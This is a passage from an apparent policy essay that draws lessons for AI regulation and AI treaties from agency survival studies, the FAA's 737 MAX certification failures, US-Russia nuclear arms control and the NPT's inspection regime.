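Limits on party membership more than doubled an agency's chance of reaching fifty years. But after Lewis allowed for the other features, agencies under a board or commission were much less likely to last that long than those under a single head. All these figures depend heavily on the model, because the data end in 1997 and only agencies created in the first year or two of the period could have reached fifty.

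Lewis's explanation is that Congress mostly closes agencies whose policies it dislikes. Successive presidents differ sharply, while the middle of Congress moves slowly, so an agency that presidents cannot steer tends to stay closer to what Congress wants. Lewis assumes this link and does not test it directly. Fixed terms and party limits do little to make an agency legally harder to abolish, so their association with long life gives the explanation some support, though the result for fixed terms is statistically the weakest. Insulated agencies may also last longer because politicians insulate the ones they already care most about. Lewis controls for the political conditions at an agency's founding, which only partly addresses this possibility.

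New Deal organisations with a board were at greater risk of abolition than others for about their first six and a half years, and at lower risk afterwards. Organisations independent of the existing bureaucracy showed nearly the same pattern, with the change at about five and a half years. Boin and colleagues had only 63 cases, all from one unusual period, so the exact timings mean little. Even so, the pattern complicates the advice for anyone designing a new institution, because a young agency may need a powerful patron at the stage when its designers are most anxious to make it independent.

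### British agencies under changing governments

If American agencies are less likely to survive when their opponents take power, British agencies should be even more vulnerable. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually pass any law it wants, and no separately elected president can block it.

In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2014) tested this on 723 public bodies that operated at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008. They recorded 420 terminations, about 7% a year. Their definition was broader than Lewis's and included mergers, splits and privatisations, so the two rates are not really comparable.

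Right-wing governments closed more bodies when public debt was at ordinary levels, but the ideological distance between the current government and the one that had set up a body made no difference. The role of debt is confusing, because high debt went with more closures among bodies three to seven years old but fewer among the very young and the old. Left-wing governments also responded more strongly to high debt.

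Regulators were about half as likely to be abolished in a given year as bodies that represented consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty expected this, because governments use regulators to make promises. An investor in a water company wants to know that the rules on prices will outlast the current minister, and a government that abolishes the regulator damages its own credibility. An AI regulator would have this protection only if someone important relied on its promises. Companies that had spent heavily to meet its standards might do so, particularly if abolition would let in competitors that had not spent the money.

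The finding on changes of government rests on little evidence, because the governing party changed only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour won in 1997 after moving towards the centre. In 2010, two years after the data end, a new coalition announced that it would abolish 192 public bodies. Greasley and Hanretty warn that their period of long single-party governments may not be a guide to later periods.

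The result is less comforting under one of their possible explanations, which is that British agencies survive a change of government because they adjust to what the new ministers want. The ministers then have no need to abolish them.

### What Trump v. Slaughter changes

American presidents have recently gained much more power to make agencies obey. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The statute allowed dismissal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and he alleged none of these. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the statute's limits on dismissal were unconstitutional. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that Congress had relied on when it designed independent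 commissions.

The case concerned one commission, but members of dozens of others have similar protections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove those members at will too. The majority's reasoning covers agencies that exercise executive power, which includes making binding rules for private parties, judging cases against them and suing them in federal court. An AI regulator with any real authority over frontier developers would do at least one of these. Congress might still be able to protect the members of a purely advisory body, but such a body couldn't compel a company to do anything.

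On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's distinct historical tradition, which a new AI agency could hardly claim. The Court also left open how far a president can remove officials below the top of an agency. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority's language was exceptionally broad and could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. If lower courts read it that way, presidential control could extend to the engineers who test a model as well as the commissioners who vote on the results.

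Fixed terms and limits on one party's seats, two features that Lewis associated with long-lived agencies, therefore now offer much less protection. A fixed term means little if the president can end it early, and a limit on one party's seats doesn't require the president to keep anyone from the other party. Lewis's estimates describe agencies whose protections Congress and the courts still respected, so they are a poor guide to how long a new commission would last.

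It is hard to say whether abolition will now become more common. Lewis's theory implies that it will, because agencies under closer presidential control should drift further from what Congress wants. The British explanation suggests that it will become less common, because a president who can replace an agency's leaders has less reason to close it. In that case, fewer agencies would be abolished even as agencies lost their independence.

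Congress could respond by requiring a quorum before a commission acts, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service notes that such rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. They are better at preventing a president from misusing an AI regulator than at preventing a president from letting the regulator do nothing.

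### The aviation regulator and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) shows that an agency can fail badly even when nobody is trying to abolish it. It was created by statute in 1958, employs tens of thousands of people, and would count as a survivor in any of the studies above. Yet between 2012 and 2019 it failed at one of its central tasks, checking that a new airliner is safe.

Since the 1950s the law has let the FAA delegate tests and approvals to qualified people outside the government, many of them engineers at the manufacturers. Under the older arrangement, the FAA appointed these engineers and they reported directly to it. A 2005 rule let manufacturers set up their own units to act for the FAA and choose the staff. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office of fewer than 50 people.

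The FAA had good reasons to delegate. The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not have hired enough specialists to replace them. American airlines had no major fatal crash between 2009 and 2018, so the arrangement appeared to work.

Boeing launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a more efficient Airbus. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled when the nose was high, and Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. In the original design, MCAS acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and moved the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The new version could act repeatedly and relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

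The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that some FAA flight-test staff had heard that MCAS had been made more powerful, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft and the officials who decided what training pilots would need said they had not. Boeing never sent the FAA safety documents describing the more powerful version. In March 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed because it believed the system would hardly ever operate.

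Investigators for the transportation committee of the House of Representatives also found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session. In it, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about four seconds.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software repeatedly forced the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. The FAA issued a directive reminding pilots how to respond, and in December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way, killing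 157 people. China grounded the MAX on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March.

The second crash is more troubling than the first as evidence about institutions. By then the FAA had a wreck, a suspected cause and a numerical estimate of the danger, but it still had not removed the hazard more than four months after the first crash.

### Regulatory capture or lost expertise

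Many critics called this regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Daniel Carpenter, who co-wrote the work on agency lifetimes, and the historian David Moss warned in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people often allege capture without proving it. A policy that helps an industry may also help the public, and a regulator can make a bad decision for other reasons. Carpenter and Moss would require an accuser to say what the public interest was, and to show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, that the industry intended this, and that it did something that could have caused it.

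Parts of the MAX case meet that standard fairly well. Manufacturers lobbied for more delegation, and Congress pressed the FAA to delegate more in a law that President Trump signed just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash. House investigators described two disputes in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists, one over protecting the MAX's rudder cables and the other over protecting another Boeing airliner from lightning. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees who acted for the FAA and answered the question reported possible undue pressure.

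The concealment of MCAS fits less well with the view that the FAA would do whatever Boeing asked, because Boeing would then have had no need to deceive it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, although a jury later acquitted the one whom prosecutors put on trial. On this point, it seems more likely that the FAA no longer knew enough to ask the right questions. An international panel of aviation authorities similarly found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

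A regulator can lose expertise without anyone intending it. When it delegates a task, its engineers stop practising that task. The best of them may leave for better-paid and more interesting work at the manufacturer, and those who remain find it harder to judge what the manufacturer's staff tell them. They then have a reason to delegate more. Capture and the loss of expertise can also reinforce each other, since an official who cannot evaluate a company's argument has little basis for rejecting it.

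Capture and lack of expertise need different remedies. Rules on lobbying and on jobs in industry might reduce capture, but inspectors would still need to learn how flight software works, and strict rules on later employment could make experts harder to recruit. AI regulators start with the disadvantage that the FAA acquired over decades. Most of the people who understand frontier models best already work for the companies that build them, and those companies decide much of what outsiders can see.

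### Reform, and a door panel

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, whose provisions closely match what had gone wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems and any changes to them. The FAA must approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf, and supervisors who put improper pressure on those employees face penalties. The FAA must also review new safety-critical features itself before delegating their certification.

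Congress relaxed one part of the act only two years after passing it. The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after 27 December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the date, and redesigning their cockpits would have been expensive. In December 2022, Congress lifted the deadline for them in exchange for some other safety improvements. The exemption may have been sensible, since pilots would otherwise have had to switch between different cockpits.

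On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a nearly new MAX flown by Alaska Airlines. Nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts and not put them back. The reform had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs, but this fault arose in manufacturing, where the FAA still relied largely on checking the company's records. Mike Whitaker, then head of the agency, told senators that its approach had been too hands-off. In 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and faulted the FAA for failing to deal with a problem it had found repeatedly in its own audits.

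The FAA responded more forcefully than it had in 2018. It grounded the affected aircraft within a day, put more inspectors in the factories and capped Boeing's MAX production at 38 aircraft a month. This shows that a weakened regulator can recover some of its authority, though it took three accidents and 346 deaths. The recovery also has to last through changes of leadership. Whitaker resigned about fifteen months into a five-year term, on the day the presidency changed hands in January 2025.

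In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing staff to issue the final safety certificates for some new aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. The next month it raised the production limit to 42. The agency argued that sharing the certification work would give its inspectors more time to watch the aircraft being built. That would be a good use of their time, but the FAA had once made a similar argument for delegation, saying it let staff concentrate on the greatest risks.

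## Nuclear arms limits between Washington and Moscow, 1972 to 2026

The agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit their nuclear arsenals are probably the closest precedent for a treaty between the United States and China to limit frontier AI. Each side could enforce the limits only by watching the other, complaining, and threatening to build more weapons, and an AI treaty would have the same weakness. Congress could order the FAA to change how it worked after the 737 MAX crashes, but nobody has that kind of authority over two nuclear powers.

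| Agreement | What it limited | In force | How it ended | Main shock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Launchers for long-range missiles | 1972–1977 | Five-year term ran out, but both sides kept to it | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew | New president, changed technology, third powers |
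| SALT II | Long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | Never, but both sides said they would observe it | The United States stopped observing it in 1986 | War in Afghanistan, new president |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating | New Russian missile, China outside the treaty, new president |
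| START I | Long-range weapons and their warheads | 1994–2009 | Fixed term ran out | None |
| New START | The same, at much lower levels | 2011–2026 | Fixed term ran out | War in Ukraine, China outside the treaty, new president |

### SALT II: a limit without a treaty

President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement on the same day in May 1972. The Interim Agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. When it expired in October 1977, its successor was not ready, and both governments said they would keep to the limits anyway.

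President Carter and Brezhnev signed the successor, SALT II, in June 1979. It allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, and later 2,250. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote. The Senate never ratified the treaty, which would have expired at the end of 1985. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against SALT II, but as president he said he would do nothing to undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. In 1985 he had an older missile submarine dismantled so that a new one would not take the United States over one of the limits. He abandoned the policy in May 1986, citing Soviet violations, and the United States went over a limit that November.

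An unratified limit therefore lasted about seven years, through a war and the election of a president who opposed it. It helped that each side could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, without needing permission. The limits were also fairly easy to meet. They mostly covered launchers, and the two sides together added thousands of warheads while complying. An informal limit on AI might also hold if it restricted something rivals could count from outside, such as very large data centres, and left plenty of room below the ceiling. A tight limit on what developers train inside those data centres would be much harder to maintain through mutual restraint.

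### The ABM Treaty: one president's decision

The ABM Treaty restricted missile defences because each side would otherwise have built more missiles to get through the other's. It barred both countries from defending their whole territory, and after 1974 it allowed each to protect only one area, with at most 100 interceptors. The treaty had no expiry date, but either side could leave on six months' notice under the usual "supreme interests" clause.

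The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived serious disputes and the collapse of the Soviet Union. In 1983 American intelligence spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in a part of Siberia where the treaty prohibited one. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, and then dismantled the radar. The Reagan administration, meanwhile, argued for a reading of the treaty that would have let it test missile defences in space.

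In December 2001, George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His election was the immediate cause, but technology and third countries also played a part. Interceptors had improved enough for their supporters to hope they could stop a handful of missiles, and Bush was mainly worried about an attack from a country such as North Korea or Iran. The treaty banned a nationwide defence against missiles from any country, including those that had never signed it.

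President George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking Congress, although joining a treaty requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. Some members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal court dismissed the case. Any AI treaty that the United States joined by the same route would also be easier to leave than to join, because a president could withdraw without the approval of Congress.

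The immediate damage was smaller than critics had feared. Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, but in May 2002 he and Bush signed another agreement that capped each side at 2,200 deployed warheads. Russia did abandon START II, which had never taken effect and would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

Some of the consequences took much longer to appear. In 2018 Putin presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. According to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), one of them, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, flew a claimed 14,000 km in an October 2025 test but is probably still years from deployment. Because the weapons were slow to develop, both governments had years in which they could have negotiated a replacement.

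### The INF Treaty: inspections ended 18 years early

The INF Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in 1987, abolished a class of weapon. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles in front of each other's inspectors. The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted only 13 years and expired in 2001, 18 years before the treaty ended.

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty. American officials later dated the first tests to the late 2000s, several years after the last inspection. Russia denied the charge and accused the United States of installing launchers in Romania that could fire banned missiles. More years of inspection might not have caught the Russian missile, since inspectors visited only declared sites. But without inspections, each side had only its own intelligence and the other's denials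 to go on.

Obama stayed in the treaty after making the accusation, but Donald Trump repeated it and withdrew, effective 2 August 2019. His administration also objected that China, which had never been a party, had built a large force of missiles in the forbidden range. This is a common way for a two-party limit to lose support. Even if both parties comply fully, the limit becomes less attractive to them each year as someone else builds what they have given up.

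Washington and Moscow had destroyed every missile in the class, but they still knew how to build them. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have prohibited. Russia has gone further, firing a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with conventional warheads since November 2024. Kristensen and Korda report that Russia also seems to have deployed the missile in Belarus.

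The treaty lasted 31 years on paper. If the American accusation is correct, Russia complied fully for only about twenty of them.

### New START: a fixed term

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The cap on launchers made it harder to keep spare ones ready for a sudden expansion. Satellites can count silos but cannot see the warheads under a missile's nose cone. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) describes the treaty as the first to let inspectors count those warheads directly.

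New START took effect 14 months after START I expired. The 2002 cap still applied during the gap, but it had added no inspections. General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, warned senators in 2010 that without a new treaty the United States would have no insight into what Russia was doing.

Even so, ratifying New START was difficult. A group of Republican senators led by Jon Kyl demanded a long-term plan and more money for modernising nuclear weapons. The Obama administration raised its spending estimates. The Senate then approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, six more than the two-thirds it needed, although Kyl voted against it.

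New START had a ten-year term, which the parties could extend once by up to five years. It would end unless both governments agreed to extend it, whereas the ABM and INF treaties continued by default until a president chose to withdraw. In 2020 the first Trump administration held off on extending New START while it tried to bring China into the talks. Joe Biden and Putin agreed on a five-year extension on 3 February 2021, two days before the deadline and two weeks after Biden took office. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty might well have ended five years earlier.

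### How verification failed first

By then the inspections had already stopped. Both sides suspended them in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Relations became far worse after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and in February 2023 Russia formally suspended its part in the inspections and data exchanges. Putin's conditions for resuming were that the United States stop supporting Ukraine and that Britain and France join arms control talks. A month later, as Isachenkov reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* (2023), a senior Russian diplomat confirmed that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces. The United States withheld its own data in return.

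Russia could have withdrawn from the treaty on three months' notice. Instead it suspended its participation, which ended most of the United States' means of checking Russian forces but left the treaty's limits on American forces in place. Putin said Russia would continue to respect the central limits.

Russia seems to have more or less kept to the limits. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024, but had high confidence that it had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. American intelligence could evidently still rule out a large breach, but it could no longer tell whether Russia was just under the limit or just over it.

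Verification that could miss a few extra warheads among 1,550 may be good enough for nuclear forces, since so few would hardly change the balance. It might not be good enough for AI, if one undeclared training run could produce a dangerous system. In January 2026, New START's limits were still legally in force, nearly six years after the last inspection. Anyone then considering a safety declaration that rested on a similar treaty would have learned much more from the date inspectors last had access than from the expiry date.

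### Expiry in February 2026

New START did not allow a second extension. A formal successor would have needed a new negotiation and another two-thirds vote in the Senate, and Washington wanted a different kind of agreement. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Thomas DiNanno, the American official in charge of arms control, prioritized covering all of Russia's nuclear weapons, including the shorter-range ones that New START left out, and addressing the growth of China's arsenal. China replied that it would not join disarmament negotiations at this stage because the two largest nuclear powers should make cuts first. Kristensen and Korda put China's stockpile at about 620 warheads, against 3,700 for the United States and 4,400 for Russia.

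The American objections were reasonable. The treaty ignored most of Russia's shorter-range weapons and all of China's, which left large and growing gaps. But each remedy needed the agreement of someone who preferred things as they were.

The obstacles to ratification only partly explain the outcome. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep observing New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. This would not have needed a Senate vote. Trump called it a good idea, but his government never formally responded, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

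### What has happened since

Six days after the expiry, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits for as long as the United States did. DiNanno pointed out that the United States still had nuclear capacity in reserve that it could deploy on the president's order. Outsiders no longer have official figures on deployed forces to check whether either country is staying within the limits, because those figures came from declarations that ended with the treaty.

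The best public estimates are from January 2026, just before the treaty expired. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the United States had 1,770 deployed warheads and Russia had 1,796. Both totals are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but the treaty counted warheads differently. It counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many were stored at its base, and excluded shorter-range weapons. By those rules the United States had roughly 1,420 warheads, with 1,370 on missiles and about 50 counted for deployed bombers. Russia had an estimated 1,596 on missiles alone, which is 3% over the limit, but the estimates are too rough to show that Russia exceeded it.

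It is unclear whether either side has added warheads since, but indirect evidence suggests that the American expansion had not gone far by the autumn. To comply with New START, the Navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* (Howard 2026), an October article by a naval officer, still lists only 20 operational tubes on each. Reopening the 56 disabled tubes would make room for about 220 to 280 warheads, at the four or five per missile that Kristensen and Korda consider normal. Another 400 warheads for land-based missiles are in storage. New START had kept these weapons off the missiles without requiring anyone to dismantle them, so a president could reverse much of its effect fairly quickly.

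According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), both countries will probably deploy more nuclear weapons in the coming years. Russia would do this mainly by putting more warheads on each missile as it modernises its forces. The United States could put more warheads on its existing missiles, reactivate empty launchers and add new shorter-range weapons.

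Negotiations on limits have not resumed. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement set out no steps towards limiting arsenals. It also notes, as a slightly more hopeful sign, that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. But the Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries have discussed nuclear issues with Britain and France since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. The day after the summit, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called the meeting a possible starting point. Lenta.ru's *Рябков оценил возможность продолжения переговоров по ядерному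 разоружению* (2026) quotes him as seeing no grounds to expect negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well.

Disputes unrelated to arms control have halted even preliminary talks. Washington broke off its strategic stability discussions with Moscow after Russia invaded Ukraine. China declined to continue a dialogue it had begun with the United States in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

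### How much credit the agreements deserve

For more than fifty years, Washington and Moscow kept at least some of their most important weapons under agreed limits, despite deep distrust. The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026. Several of the limits survived wars and hostile presidents, and Russia's forces stayed close to the New START ceiling even while Russia was fighting Ukraine, which the United States was arming. This record is evidence that rivals can restrain themselves at least to some extent.

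Not all of the cuts came from treaties. No agreement in force limited long-range nuclear weapons between November 1986, when the United States exceeded the SALT II limits, and December 1994, when START I took effect, yet the American stockpile roughly halved in those eight years. The end of the Cold War made both governments want fewer weapons, and in 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew thousands of shorter-range ones under parallel pledges, without a treaty or inspections. Such pledges can also lapse quietly. The United States is now developing a sea-launched nuclear cruise missile, which Kristensen and Korda call a direct violation of a promise it made in 1992.

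The agreements probably helped most when both sides already wanted restraint, because they made it predictable and let each side confirm that the other was complying. They helped much less once either side lost interest, and the reluctant side kept changing. In 2013 Putin rebuffed Obama's proposal to cut forces by another third. In 2020 the Trump administration hesitated over extending New START. By June 2023 Russia had suspended its participation and the Biden administration was offering talks without conditions, as Madhani reported in *White House wants to engage Russia on nuclear arms control post-treaty* (2023). Two years later Putin was proposing to keep the limits and Washington was not answering. A limit between two rivals lasts only as long as the less willing one accepts it, and knowing which government is reluctant today may be little help in predicting which will be reluctant in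 ten years.

The ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty, START I and New START were in force for a combined total of about 91 years, and all four ended. That gives a rough hazard rate of 4.4% a year, about six times the average for international organisations. At that rate, a treaty has about a 41% chance of lasting twenty years. The sample is tiny, and two of the four treaties ended because they reached their expiry dates, one of them while its successor was being negotiated. Counting the whole series of agreements as one institution would give a much lower rate, but it would also hide the years when the limits on long-range weapons had lapsed.

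Adding a third power would address the complaint that helped end the INF Treaty and still hinders a successor to New START. It would also let another government end the agreement. If Washington and Moscow each accounted for half of the 4.4% annual risk, and a third member independently posed the same risk as either of them, the chance of the agreement lasting twenty years would fall from 41% to about 26%. The drop might be smaller, because a government may be more willing to stay in a treaty that binds all its main rivals. For AI, leaving out a country with frontier developers would probably be worse than accepting the extra risk that the agreement ends early.

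## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970, longer than any of the agreements between Washington and Moscow. It has 191 members, and most of them have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check. A treaty that kept most countries from building frontier AI would need similar commitments from them.

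### The bargain and how long it was meant to last

New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT* traces the treaty to a UN resolution of 1961, when most observers expected the number of nuclear-armed countries to rise sharply. The treaty lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep their arsenals because they had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. In return, they must pursue disarmament. The other members give up nuclear weapons, accept inspections and get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

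Washington and Moscow wanted a permanent treaty, but West Germany, Italy and others were reluctant to bind themselves forever. They compromised on an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of members would choose to extend the treaty either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Members did not have the option of letting it lapse, whereas New START ended automatically when its time ran out.

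In May 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. To win over the doubters, the nuclear powers and their allies agreed to conclude a ban on nuclear tests and to support a zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East. The test ban has still not taken effect, and the zone does not exist. By agreeing to the indefinite extension, countries without nuclear weapons gave up their best leverage, because they could no longer threaten to grant only a short one.

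Any member can still leave under a "supreme interests" clause like the ones in the bilateral arms treaties. The member must give three months' notice and state which extraordinary events led to its decision, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT*.

### What the inspectors check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. Much of the work resembles an audit. Each country declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors check the records by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb, and they are supposed to check highly enriched uranium every month.

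Inspectors who audit only declared material will not find an undeclared plant. Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave much wider powers to inspectors, who then discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, part of it in buildings at Tuwaitha that they had never entered.

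The IAEA gained stronger inspection powers as a result. In 1992 its board confirmed that inspectors could demand access to undeclared sites. The agency also began to use intelligence from governments and to swab surfaces for traces of uranium and plutonium. In 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, which also requires participating countries to declare sites such as uranium mines and centrifuge factories, and to admit inspectors to many more places at 24 hours' notice. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

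The board has formally found six members in breach of their inspection agreements. The least serious case was in Romania, where a new government reported a small plutonium experiment by the dictatorship it had replaced.

| Member | What it hid | What exposed it | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iraq | Uranium enrichment | Inspections after a lost war | Inspectors dismantled the programme |
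| North Korea | Plutonium | The IAEA's own samples in 1992 | It left the treaty and built weapons |
| Libya | Centrifuges and a bomb design | American and British intelligence | It gave up the programme in 2003 |
| Iran | Enrichment plants and other nuclear work | An exile group and foreign intelligence | The dispute continues |
| Syria | A reactor | Israeli intelligence | Israel bombed the reactor in 2007 |

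The agency's ordinary work uncovered the breach only in North Korea. An AI inspectorate that audited only declared data centres would also miss undeclared ones, and would probably depend just as heavily on tips from intelligence services and defectors.

### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let in inspectors under its full safeguards agreement until 1992. Their samples showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two undeclared waste sites, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the treaty. It suspended its withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in exchange for fuel oil and two power reactors.

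That deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and the oil deliveries stopped. In December North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period a decade earlier.

The IAEA's board referred North Korea's case to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, the year North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon. North Korea has since tested five more and now has several dozen warheads. The treaty's members have never agreed on whether North Korea's withdrawal was valid, and the UN still counts it among the treaty's 191 parties.

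*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that no country except North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that none has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. But North Korea ran its reactor and separated its first plutonium while it was a member, and it left before it tested a bomb. A treaty's current members can therefore have a clean record partly because the worst violator has left.

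Three months' notice would not have made much difference. Other governments had almost four years between the exit and the first test, and they spent much of that time negotiating without success.

### Iran: a member that inspectors cannot check

Iran has not left the treaty, so counts of withdrawals omit it. It ratified the treaty in 1970 under the Shah and remained a member through the revolution of 1979 and an eight-year war with Iraq. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enrichment and unusually close inspections in an agreement with six powers. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and from 2019 Iran exceeded the limits one by one.

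By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% usual for weapons. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said this could be enough for up to ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in bombing the nuclear sites.

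In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. A day later its foreign minister said Iran remained committed to the treaty, according to *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (The Irish Times, 2025). On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. That war also damaged nuclear facilities, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News).

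Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Nobody outside Iran has been able to verify what happened to Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which inspectors should be checking monthly. The IAEA is also worried about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in June 2025 and that inspectors have never visited, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Inspectors had been due there on the day the bombing started. The Associated Press reports that the agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

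Iran told the agency in November 2026 that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities. It also asked for assurances that information would stay confidential, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme. The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that there was no technical obstacle to access and accused Iran of stonewalling. Both positions have some merit, because Iran has good reason to fear that the locations it lists would become targets, but it also gains from keeping its enemies unsure about the uranium.

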